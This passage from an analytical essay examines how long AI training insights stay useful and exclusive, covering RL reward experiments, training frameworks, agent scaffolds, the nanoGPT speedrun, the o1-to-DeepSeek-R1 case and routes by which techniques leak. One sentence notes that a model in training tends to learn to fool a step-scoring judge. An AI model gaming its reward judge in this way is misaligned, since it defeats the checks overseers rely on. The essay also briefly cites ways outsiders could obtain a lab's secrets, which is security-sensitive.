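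Writing code more often can't account for the whole gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, writing code in 90% of answers would have raised the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, and writing it in all of them would have raised it to 60.9%. That is a gain of at most 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin-toss reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that faulty rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, although that model almost never wrote code.

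*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a different explanation, that the Qwen models had already seen the test problems. One of Shao and colleagues' results fits this. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, the weak and faulty rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination can't explain its own results because none of its training datasets appear among Qwen's listed sources, but that list may be incomplete.

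Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared copies of Olmo 2 saved at different points in its training, using newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Two copies received exactly the same attempts and random rewards. The copy from the end of pretraining gained 2.9 points on average, and the one from slightly later, after training on more carefully chosen data had begun, gained 13.7. With a different set of attempts, the gains were 0.6 and 4.5. Mao and colleagues emphasise the best runs, one of which reached 80% accuracy, but the averages show that most runs gained far less.

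In another comparison, both copies began with 3.5% accuracy. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the starting scores.

Results from a single model family are poor evidence of how long a method will stay useful. Many public experiments have used only Qwen models, and a technique that works on them may fail on a laboratory's next base model. Companies can test methods on their own models and may know which ones carry over. An outsider who stole one of those methods would still have to test whether it worked on a different base model.

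### Does reinforcement learning gain from scale?

Forethought argues that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks probably becomes more valuable as models grow. A model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes. The earlier calculation for easy tasks also applies to hard ones. If a small model solves a task 1% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer, so it learns nothing from them. A larger model that succeeds 10% of the time learns from more than 80% of its groups. If this explanation is right, a reinforcement-learning technique would become more valuable to its holder with each larger model, as the Transformer did.

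Some experiments support this. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, the mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, early copies of Olmo 2 hardly improved even with correct rewards, but later copies of the same size improved a lot.

But a larger model's higher final score doesn't show that training helped it more, because it may have started higher. To show that the gain grows with scale, researchers would need to compare the improvement, A − R₀, across models that differ only in size, or calculate how much extra pretraining would have the same effect. The two models in Khatri and colleagues' comparison differ in design and pretraining data as well as size. The Olmo experiments avoid that problem, but they cover the length and content of pretraining for one 7-billion-weight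 model, not the effect of model size.

Forethought itself calls the evidence suggestive, not conclusive. Nobody has published a curve of compute-equivalent gain for reinforcement learning like the one for the Transformer. It would be hard to produce because the main benefit may be on tasks unlike those in training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that. A large laboratory could get closer to an answer by applying the same recipe to its own models at several sizes.

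### Training software

In 2018, OpenAI used the same reinforcement-learning system, Rapid, to train a team of AI players for the video game Dota 2 and a robot hand that turned a block in its fingers. The models and tasks had almost nothing in common, but both projects used Rapid to collect experience on thousands of processors and learn from it with the PPO algorithm.

A more recent case is slime, a training framework that the Chinese developer Zhipu built and released as open-source software. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes training with it, and six months later Zhipu used it again for its next major model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the team relied on slime's existing capabilities instead of adding new system components. They used its flexible interface to write separate procedures for reasoning tasks, tool use and multi-turn conversations, and sped it up with lower-precision arithmetic and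 multi-token prediction. Regular status checks let the system detect failed servers and keep running.

Other frameworks have lasted at least as long. The DAPO team built on verl in March 2025, and *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists verl as widely used, along with slime and OpenRLHF. All three added truncated importance sampling within about two weeks of its publication in August 2025. The frameworks have stayed in use through several versions of the update rule because a programmer can replace the rule without replacing the rest of the framework.

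Long agent tasks required deeper changes. In the simplest design, the chips generate a batch of attempts, wait for all of them to finish, and then train. If most attempts take ten minutes and one takes an hour, most of the chips sit idle for 50 minutes. Zhipu therefore built a mode that runs generation and training on separate chips, so that neither has to wait for the other.

That solution creates a problem for the update rule, because the trainer changes the weights before a long attempt finishes, so an older version of the model wrote some or all of it. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) points out that batches of such attempts violate the assumptions behind PPO, and that a single reward at the end of a long task gives a noisier signal. In their tests, Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of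 the generators. The best limit would probably differ for tasks that last hours.

New chips can also widen the gap between the two programs' probabilities. Recent ones calculate much faster at low precision, which encourages developers to generate attempts with less precise numbers than they use in training. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, truncated importance sampling keeps training stable even when the generating model's numbers are very coarse. This correction, invented for one version of the software, should therefore become more useful on later hardware.

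A framework's overall design therefore lasts for several models, but its engineers have to keep working on the code. Someone who stole the code but lacked their expertise would be left with a system suited to last year's tasks and chips. The theft might also gain them little, because good frameworks are already free. Closed laboratories may have much better ones, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell.

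### Scaffolds that newer models don't need

Scaffolds become outdated faster than anything else in this section, at least in companies' published accounts. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a scaffold that let Claude models build complete applications over several hours. An earlier version used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to rush to finish when it estimated that its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once, was nearly full. To deal with this, the scaffold regularly started a new agent with an empty window and a written handover.

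With Claude Opus 4.5, the problem largely went away, and the engineer removed the resets. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls them "dead weight". Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November, so the resets helped its newest model for about two months. However, Opus is a more capable line than Sonnet, so some of the difference may come from that rather than from the passage of time.

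The next version of the scaffold had three agents. A planner turned a short request into a specification, a generator wrote the code one feature at a time, and an evaluator used the finished program and reported bugs. In a test with Opus 4.5, the engineer asked for a tool to make simple video games. Working alone, the model produced a tool whose games didn't respond to the player. With the scaffold, it produced a tool that worked, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

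The engineer then tried to simplify the scaffold. A drastic cut made the results worse and left it unclear which part had mattered, so the engineer began removing one component at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, while this work was under way, which gave the engineer another reason to simplify. With the new model, the generator no longer needed the feature-by-feature schedule and worked coherently for over two hours without it. The engineer kept the planner, because the generator attempted much less without one, and kept the evaluator but had it check the work only at the end. The evaluator still found important gaps in a music program, such as a record button that recorded nothing. The engineer judged that it was no longer worth using on easier tasks.

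This is one person's judgement of a few finished applications, so it can't show how much each component contributed. Other researchers have seen the same general pattern. An abstract for a University of Washington talk, *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, describes changes that improved agents but helped less, stopped helping or did harm when a newer model replaced the old one. The speaker attributes this to many of the changes fitting the quirks of a particular model.

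Some scaffold components become more valuable with newer models. The clearest example is compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work to make room for more. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* gives results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much compaction the scaffold allowed. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 improved when allowed more compaction, reaching 68%, and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models would probably have done better even without compaction, so compaction doesn't account for all of the increase.

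Scaffold components that compensate for a model's weakness seem to become obsolete sooner than those that give it something it can't provide for itself. For example, a model needs outside software to keep a permanent record of its work, and an isolated computer to run code safely. Anthropic has built its hosted agent service around this distinction, separating the record, the control loop and the computer so that engineers can replace any of them without changing the others. The company hopes that the interfaces between them will outlast every current scaffold, but the service is too new to show whether they will.

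### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps for a while and then holds progress back. He wrote that methods based on search and learning overtake these systems as computing gets cheaper, and his examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

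The history of scaffolds fits this lesson well. A schedule that makes a model build one feature at a time reflects an engineer's idea of how to organise work, and it became unnecessary with a stronger model. Compaction, which lets the model choose what to remember, became more valuable. The lesson also fits data filters that help small training runs but may eventually hold back very large ones.

The essay explains much less about update rules. GSPO and truncated importance sampling correct errors in how training uses its own data; they don't contain human knowledge about mathematics or programming. Without such corrections, more compute can make a model worse, as Alibaba's engineers found when their models collapsed. Khatri and colleagues cite the essay for a narrower point, that a method which looks best on a small compute budget can do worse than others on a large one. Their curves make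 that point testable for each method, unlike the essay's general claim.

The essay also gives no timetable. Anthropic's evaluator may become unnecessary, but in early 2026 it was still finding bugs that customers would have noticed. The engineer who built it expects useful scaffolds to change rather than disappear as models improve. For a company that releases a new model every few months, the ability to find the next useful scaffold quickly may matter more than any scaffold it has now, and a thief can't copy that ability from a code repository.

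## How gains add up over several generations

A developer that finds one good technique a year has five to use in its model after five years. People who call this compounding can mean any of three things. Gains may multiply within one recipe, so that if two techniques each halve the compute needed, using both cuts it to a quarter. An old gain may apply to larger training runs, so that a technique that halves the compute saves a thousand times as many FLOP when runs are a thousand times bigger. Or one insight may help the developer find the next.

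The point about budgets is simple arithmetic and holds as long as the technique keeps working. The other two are claims about how research goes, and they could be false.

### Whether separate gains multiply

When Gundlach and colleagues combined changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, they measured a combined gain of only 7.9-fold, which is 67% of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a laboratory has five techniques that each give a 1.2-fold gain. If the techniques are independent, their combined gain is 1.2⁵, or 2.49-fold. If the combined gain falls short by the same logarithmic proportion as in the study, it is about 1.84-fold.

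The 67% is a shaky figure. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four refinements that separate a modern Transformer from the 2017 design. Measured one at a time, the newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17, the newer position encoding 1.44, and normalising the signals before each layer instead of after it 1.87. With some smaller effects, the product is 3.55. Reverting all four refinements at once cost a factor of only 1.33 according to the fitted curves, or 2.7 according to individual training runs. The five imaginary techniques come out very differently depending on which figure one uses:

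| Basis for the overlap | Share of the logarithmic gain kept | Five gains of 1.2 give |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 100% | 2.49 |
| Four refinements, individual runs | 78% | 2.04 |
| All changes since the LSTM | 67% | 1.84 |
| Four refinements, fitted curves | 23% | 1.23 |

In the bottom row, five techniques are worth hardly more than one.

Techniques that fix the same faults can reduce each other's gains, but this experiment is poor evidence of that. Suppose two techniques fix the same fault, and either one alone gives a 1.5-fold gain. If researchers add each to the old recipe separately, they will measure a 1.5-fold gain both times and predict a 2.25-fold gain for the pair, when the pair still gives only 1.5. But if they remove the techniques one at a time from the finished recipe, each will look worthless, because the other still fixes the fault.

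When Gundlach and colleagues removed components from a modern model, the gains they measured for each component were too large, which happens when components depend on each other. They compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than the original Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit the engine. If they are right, a rival who obtains one component of a well-matched recipe should expect a smaller gain than the laboratory measured by removing it, and would do much better with the whole recipe.

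### The nanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of accumulating gains comes from a contest. Entrants race to train a language model with about 124 million weights, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, using eight H100 chips. They can't change the data, and anyone who changes the training method must repeat the run enough times to show that it really reaches the target. Keller Jordan's project page, *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists the early records, and later participants have described the rest.

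| Date | Record | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Baseline by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | The Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster attention software and much longer inputs |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | About 16 changes over three months |
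| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | A correction to the output of attention |

That is a 33-fold speedup from about 80 records, or roughly 4.5% per record. Each entrant starts from the previous record's code, so the individual gains necessarily multiply to the total. Most of the time saved came from doing less arithmetic. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, attributes only about a 1.1-fold speedup to better use of the chips, although it relies on AI models' estimates of each entry's FLOP.

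*modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) lists the best-known parts of the recipe just before the May 2026 record. The Muon optimizer, the simple activation function ReLU², extra embeddings mixed into the attention layers, sliding-window attention and low-precision arithmetic in the last layer had all been part of it since January 2025 or earlier.

Contributors replaced or deleted much of the rest. The attention software behind the November 2024 jump lasted less than a year. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (Dial, 2025) describes replacing it with FlashAttention 3 while still preventing the model from looking across document boundaries. Contributors also switched to a more accurate formula for the central calculation in Muon. One contributor deleted the first feed-forward layer and trained for a few more steps to compensate, which saved about 1.5 seconds overall. A February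 2026 entry, *New Record* (chrisjmccormick, 2026), removed a set of learned multipliers that earlier entrants had placed after attention, one of several changes that together saved about a second.

The contest also has clear cases of two techniques fixing the same fault. djdumpling and two classmates gave the model adjustable temperatures, which control how sharply each attention head concentrates on a few tokens. Within 200 steps, training had pushed nearly all of them back to 1, the value that changes nothing, because the recipe already scaled attention in other ways. They also added an attention sink, a dummy entry that a head can attend to when it has nothing useful to look up. The sink made no difference because the marker at the start of each document already served that purpose. Either technique might have looked like a real advance in a recipe without those features.

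The team tried a couple of dozen ideas, and one produced a record. When a token attends to itself, the output of attention partly repeats information that the network already has. Subtracting that part, by an amount that each head learns, lowered the loss enough to cut training from 1,440 steps to 1,410. On the team's development machine, removing those 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds and the extra calculation took 1.09, for a net gain of 0.55 seconds. djdumpling argues that the idea succeeded because it added something new, so it didn't have to outperform a component that other people had spent months tuning.

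The record fell by a factor of 1.7 in the seven months to May 2026, faster than in the nine months before, so a gain of less than 1% does not necessarily mean that contestants are running out of ideas. Wang (2026) announced a further record of 77.34 seconds in June.

### Taking the stacked gains to larger models

The contest has a second track, for a model with about 350 million weights. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the recipe for the smaller model and cut the second track's record from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes in one step. He had also tried an earlier version of the recipe on a model with 1.5 billion weights.

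| Larger model | Baseline | With the speedrun recipe | Gain | Gain on the small track at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, January 2025 | 5.8 hours | 29.3 minutes | 11.9 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 billion weights, October 2024 | $576 | $233 | 2.5 | 3.4 to 3.8 |

Most, but not all, of the gain carried over. The 1.5-billion-weight comparison is looser because it measures the cost of reaching a given score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, rather than the time to reach a given loss. Even so, the two results suggest that smaller models gain more, and *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also finds slightly larger gains at smaller sizes.

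Individual components had different results across the two tracks. The low-precision last layer set a record on the small track in January 2025, but three months later a contributor removed it from the larger track as part of another record. Backout lets the model subtract some of what its earlier layers contributed, when that information was useful as context but unhelpful for the final prediction. *modded nanogpt backout* (snimu, 2025) introduced it on the larger track, where it saved 8.5 seconds out of 23 minutes. Dial then reproduced it on the small track and reported a saving of about 2 seconds out of 2 minutes 20 seconds.

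Karpathy's nanochat project has stricter rules, which require each improvement to work on models of different depths. Its leaderboard measures the time needed to match the largest GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests. In January 2026 a run took 3.04 hours and cost about $73. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that many of the latest improvements had come from the speedrun.

In March 2026 Karpathy's autoresearch system let an AI agent experiment on a 12-layer nanochat model for about two days. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. These worked together, both on that model and on a 24-layer one, where they cut the leaderboard time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an average of about 0.6% per change. Without the separate gain from each change, nobody can tell how much was lost in combining them, but the gains clearly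 didn't cancel out. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun code, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Backout was among the changes that helped.

These results offer some support for the idea that small gains accumulate and carry over, but only across small increases in scale. Nanochat's January run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about two million times as much. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points out that the speedrun record mostly shows ideas that worked, that models with more than 100 billion weights may need very different ones, and that pretraining is only one part of AI research. Jordan himself doubts that some of the methods will scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Closed laboratories can check whether their own gains carry over to much larger training runs,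 but they don't publish the results.

### How one insight leads to another

One insight helps find the next most directly by making experiments faster. djdumpling's team repeated their main comparisons ten times to separate small effects from chance. At about 80 seconds a run, ten repeats take less than 14 minutes. With the 2024 baseline, they would have taken seven and a half hours, and few people would have tested for an effect of half a second.

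Insights from one problem can also apply to another. Jordan and his collaborators worked out many of the details of Muon in an earlier contest to train small image classifiers as fast as possible. They then used it in the language-model speedrun, well before DeepSeek adopted it for V4.

The best public evidence from a leading laboratory is a conversation that OpenAI released in April 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked three colleagues who had helped build GPT-4.5 how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. OpenAI had already used techniques and software from the GPT-4.5 project to build GPT-4o, a model of roughly GPT-4's class. Paino said that run had needed far fewer people. Daniel Selsam, another of the three, added that just knowing something is possible makes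 it much easier to do.

The figure of five to ten people was an offhand guess in a company's own video, and those people would have relied on clusters, data and software that many others maintain. It still suggests that much hard-won knowledge ends up in tools that a small team can use. By 2025, however, a leading laboratory had little reason to want another GPT-4, so the knowledge was valuable mainly for what it contributed to newer models.

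Some of what engineers learn never gets built into their tools. During the GPT-4.5 training run, OpenAI's engineers traced several seemingly unrelated faults to a single rare bug in a basic addition function of PyTorch, a public software library. Few of them had suspected that cause. An engineer who has lived through this will check the library sooner next time, but the habit is hard to write down in a training recipe.

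Other knowledge is easy to write down even when it is hard to explain. Dial found that the speedrun model trained noticeably faster with 56 or 72 adjustable scalars than with 64. He suspects this has to do with how the chips read memory, but he isn't sure. Someone who copied the code would get the speedup without knowing when it would stop working, and switching chips might end it.

Accumulated knowledge also includes records of failed experiments, which are more useful if they explain the failures. djdumpling's team rejected four optimizers whose slow-moving averages need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, because the whole contest run is shorter than that. The team thinks some of the four might succeed on the larger track. A rival who saw only a list of rejected optimizers could avoid methods that might help in a longer run.

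A written description of a technique often isn't enough to reproduce it, as outsiders found when they tried to match DeepSeek's results using GRPO. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested this on AI agents by giving them the code for one speedrun record and asking them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled, even with detailed hints about what had changed.

That barrier may be getting lower. In May 2026 Prime Intellect, an American AI company, had AI agents work on a version of the speedrun in which they could change little except the optimizer and its settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record. The company found the agents very good at tuning settings and combining known methods. Rivals with enough chips may be able to use agents to replace know-how gained through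 trial and error, though perhaps not know-how gained by understanding why something failed.

Undocumented knowledge disappears when the people who hold it leave. There is little public evidence on how much an AI laboratory loses this way, but other fields have well-documented cases. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads. Government auditors reported that the programme had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Engineers spent years relearning the process, and found that the original version had depended on an impurity its makers hadn't known was important.

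AI laboratories' code and training logs preserve far more than a chemical plant's records did. But the logs don't record why somebody chose a setting, and a team that no longer knows the reason may be afraid to change it. DeepSeek admitted that it kept components in V4 without knowing which were essential, which shows that this can happen even while the staff are still there.

### How fast a frozen recipe falls behind

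Suppose a laboratory stops improving its recipe, or a thief copies the recipe and never changes it. If everyone else's methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years the others need only 1/gᵗ as much compute for the same result. This gap depends heavily on g, and published estimates of g vary widely.

Ho and colleagues estimated an eight-month halving time in 2024, which is equivalent to about 3-fold progress a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold in 2025. Epoch AI's work of December 2025 suggests about 6-fold, with wide uncertainty. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that "catch-up" progress might be as fast as 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that an earlier model has already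 reached.

At the other end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* calculates a gain of 1.6-fold a year by comparing the speedrun with the original GPT-2, with data and model size held fixed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.

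| Estimate | Gain per year | Gap after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core algorithm only | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Speedrun analysis, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 5.2 |
| Amodei | 4 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | 6 | 14.7 |
| Scher, catch-up | 60 | 465 |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The estimate from Ho and colleagues probably overstates how fast a modern training recipe falls behind, because it includes the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. A laboratory that stopped updating its Transformer recipe would still keep that advantage.

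Byrnes suspects that company figures like Amodei's count some progress twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and drops to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then bring it back to 60%. They may record a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider would see only more chips. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, and Amodei has far more information. Even if Byrnes is wrong about the figures, the example matters for a frozen recipe, because someone who moved it to a new cluster without redoing this work would be stuck at 40%.

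The low estimates leave out much of what laboratories now work on, including better data and reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run. A laboratory that stopped updating its training methods just before that shift would have fallen far behind within a few months, whatever the average rate of progress.

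Scher's figure is the least suitable for this purpose because developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of stronger models, which saves a lot of compute without improving the underlying methods. For a full recipe at a leading company, a gap of between 3-fold and 15-fold after 18 months seems a reasonable guess, but the companies' own records would be much better evidence than any of these estimates.

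A recipe can fall behind even when most of its components are still good. The speedrun code from January 2025 takes 2.2 times as long as the record from May 2026, but it already contained Muon, ReLU² and the other long-lived parts on djdumpling's list. Someone who had kept that code could add most of the later changes one at a time, as the contributors did, instead of starting again.

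## How long an insight stays with its first holder

A technique may keep improving models for a decade, but it gives its first holder an advantage only until rivals have it too. The holder may publish it. Otherwise rivals can work it out from a product, hire someone who knows it, discover it on their own, or steal it.

Every rival learns of a published technique on the same day. Techniques that spread by other routes usually reach one company at a time, and that company has good reason to keep quiet. A rival that steals a technique may therefore keep it secret from other companies for years, while the first holder continues to guard it without knowing that the rival already uses it.

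The risks from these routes add up. Suppose five rivals would each discover a technique independently at a rate of 0.1 times a year, and departing staff and thieves together leak it at a rate of 0.5 times a year. The combined rate is 5 × 0.1 + 0.5, or 1 a year, so the technique stays exclusive for a year on average and has a 61% chance, e^(−0.5), of staying exclusive for six months. Stopping every leak would double the average to two years. Security could not extend it further, because the rivals would still be doing their own research. These rates are illustrative, since there are no good public figures for real ones.

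### Leaks through people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways an outsider could obtain a laboratory's insights. Their experts judged several of these feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, such as exploiting exposed passwords or former employees. The experts worried most about human sources, including staff who say too much at conferences or parties. A compact idea like the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

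Researchers who change jobs remember which methods worked and which experiments failed, and they can use that knowledge without taking any files. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to remember, so a company that hires an engineer who worked on it gets only part of it. A technique is also more likely to leak as more people learn it. A company can limit an unfinished idea to a small team, but once the technique goes into every training run, many more engineers have to work with it.

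### What users can see

Insights differ greatly in how much a finished product reveals about them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders easily notice, because users can watch a model work through a problem. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's architecture from its speed and benchmark scores. A subtle training trick may leave no trace. Users normally can't tell what share of a model's training data was code, or how its developer chose that share.

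Even a visible insight usually has hidden parts. Users can see that a model reasons at length, but they can't see which attempts its developer rewarded during training. A rival who has only the product must find the hidden parts by experiment.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The case with the clearest dates began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributed the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. It also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think.

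OpenAI published a few of o1's complete chains of thought as samples but hid the rest from users, partly for "competitive advantage". In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning. In October, OpenAI posted a talk, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), in which three o1 researchers described how the model breaks problems into steps and corrects its errors.

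The first group to document its attempt to copy o1 reported after 26 days. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, studied eight of OpenAI's samples. They counted words and lines and asked two doctoral students in mathematics to trace the logic. Harder problems had longer chains of reasoning, and words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where the model reconsidered.

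Qin and colleagues thought this looked like a search through a tree of possible steps, with the model backing out of dead ends. So they tried to build such trees, using a second model to score each step. They also considered debates between models and written records of people solving problems. Training a model on 327 examples that included mistakes and corrections raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by about 8 points more than training it on direct solutions. They didn't expect to match o1, and they couldn't check whether OpenAI had done anything similar.

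Six weeks later the same group took a shortcut called distillation. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, asked o1 to solve problems and trained an open Qwen model on tens of thousands of its long solutions. The new model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini. A one-problem difference could easily be chance, but the model roughly matched o1-preview on this test 71 days after the launch, even though the group had learned almost nothing about how OpenAI trained o1. They also wrote that other teams were using distillation widely without admitting it.

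DeepSeek's paper followed on 22 January 2025, 132 days after the launch. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 79.2% for o1. On the newer AIME 2025, R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%. The table compares what OpenAI had disclosed at the launch with what DeepSeek worked out.

| Question | OpenAI's announcement | DeepSeek's paper |
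|---|---|---|
| Is it worth training a model to reason at length? | Yes, with scores | Yes, with scores |
| What kind of training? | Large-scale reinforcement learning | GRPO, with 16 attempts at each question |
| What earns a reward on reasoning tasks? | Not stated | A correct final answer in the right format |
| Does a second model need to score the steps? | Not stated | No |
| Must people write sample reasoning first? | Not stated | No, although samples make the output easier to read |

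The answers in the last three rows are surprisingly simple. DeepSeek avoided using a second model to judge the reasoning because a model in training tends to learn to fool such a judge. R1-Zero, which had no sample reasoning to imitate, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training, and its answers became longer without any instruction to lengthen them. Qin and colleagues had seen the same behaviour in o1's samples and guessed a much more complicated cause.

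### Independent discovery or copying?

OpenAI soon accused DeepSeek of distillation and told the Financial Times that it had proof, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

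Distillation can't fully explain R1, because DeepSeek also published a training method that other groups, including the DAPO team, used to improve reasoning in other models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1 (quoted in thezvi's *DeepSeek*). Chen had reason to play down a rival's originality, so his statement is good evidence for independent discovery. DeepSeek could still have benefited from training on OpenAI's outputs.

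The 132 days are an uncertain measure of how long OpenAI had the method to itself. OpenAI must have developed it before the launch, so it had the method to itself for longer than that. The lead was shorter when measured by products, because DeepSeek compared R1 with the o1 version of 17 December 2024, which was only 36 days old when the paper appeared. DeepSeek also had a head start, since it had introduced GRPO in 2024 before o1 came out.

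The launch probably helped rivals even where it gave no technical details, because it showed them that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked and roughly how large the gains could be. Before September 2024, a laboratory thinking of spending heavily on the approach had to consider that it might not work.

### What rivals do with a published technique

Rivals may need months to use a technique after reading about it. Researchers at Meta published a form of multi-token prediction in April 2024. DeepSeek cited their work when it released V3 with the technique eight months later, in December, though it must have spent some of that time training the model. Truncated importance sampling spread within weeks because programmers only had to add a correction to existing software.

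A published method can also leave out details needed to make it work. The DAPO team suspected this when it failed to match DeepSeek's results with GRPO. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the clipping limit for R1's first reinforcement-learning stage as 10, fifty times the usual 0.2. Guo and colleagues call this setting crucial because a low limit discards much of the learning signal and a high one can make training unstable. The DAPO team trained a different model, so the same value might not have solved its problem. Still, a developer can publish an idea and keep some of its advantage while the important settings stay private.

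### Publication delays and notice periods

Developers can choose when to publish and try to slow the loss of staff to competitors. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. The same month, Business Insider reported that some of the company's staff in Britain had contracts barring them from joining a competitor for up to a year after leaving. Such noncompete clauses are generally unenforceable in California, where several leading laboratories are based.

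A six-month delay in publishing a technique is useful only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. If OpenAI had planned to publish o1's method six months after the launch, DeepSeek would have published its own seven weeks before that date. A delay probably works better for a technique that no product reveals, because rivals don't know there is anything to look for.

During a year's break, the full training recipe a researcher knows falls behind by a factor of three to six, according to the middle estimates in the previous section. The researcher would still know about the longer-lived components and the failed experiments, so the break protects a company's latest settings much better than its general approach.

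These two figures show what one company thought worthwhile despite the drawbacks. Publishing late can make it harder to recruit researchers who want credit for their work, and a company may have to pay people who no longer work for it. Neither figure measures how long the company's techniques stayed exclusive.

### The lag between closed and open models

Epoch AI has estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average up to October 2025, and by about four months in the period since January 2026. The o1 case fits this range fairly well.

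The lag of three or four months measures performance, so it doesn't show how long closed laboratories' secrets last. For example, Huang and colleagues matched o1-preview on a maths test without learning OpenAI's training method. A rival can also make up for a missing technique with more chips. If the technique halves the compute that a model needs, a rival without it can get the same result with twice as much. At the recent growth rate of training compute, the compute used in the rival's runs would double in about six months. The rival might also find a different technique that works just as well.

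The lag can also overstate how long a secret lasts. A company may know how a competitor built its model but lack the chips or data to do the same. Release dates add uncertainty, because a closed laboratory may use a technique internally for months before it sells a product that contains it. The lag is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the life of a secret, but it does suggest that a closed laboratory's secrets, even taken together, rarely keep open developers far behind for long.

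### Are the most durable insights the hardest to keep?

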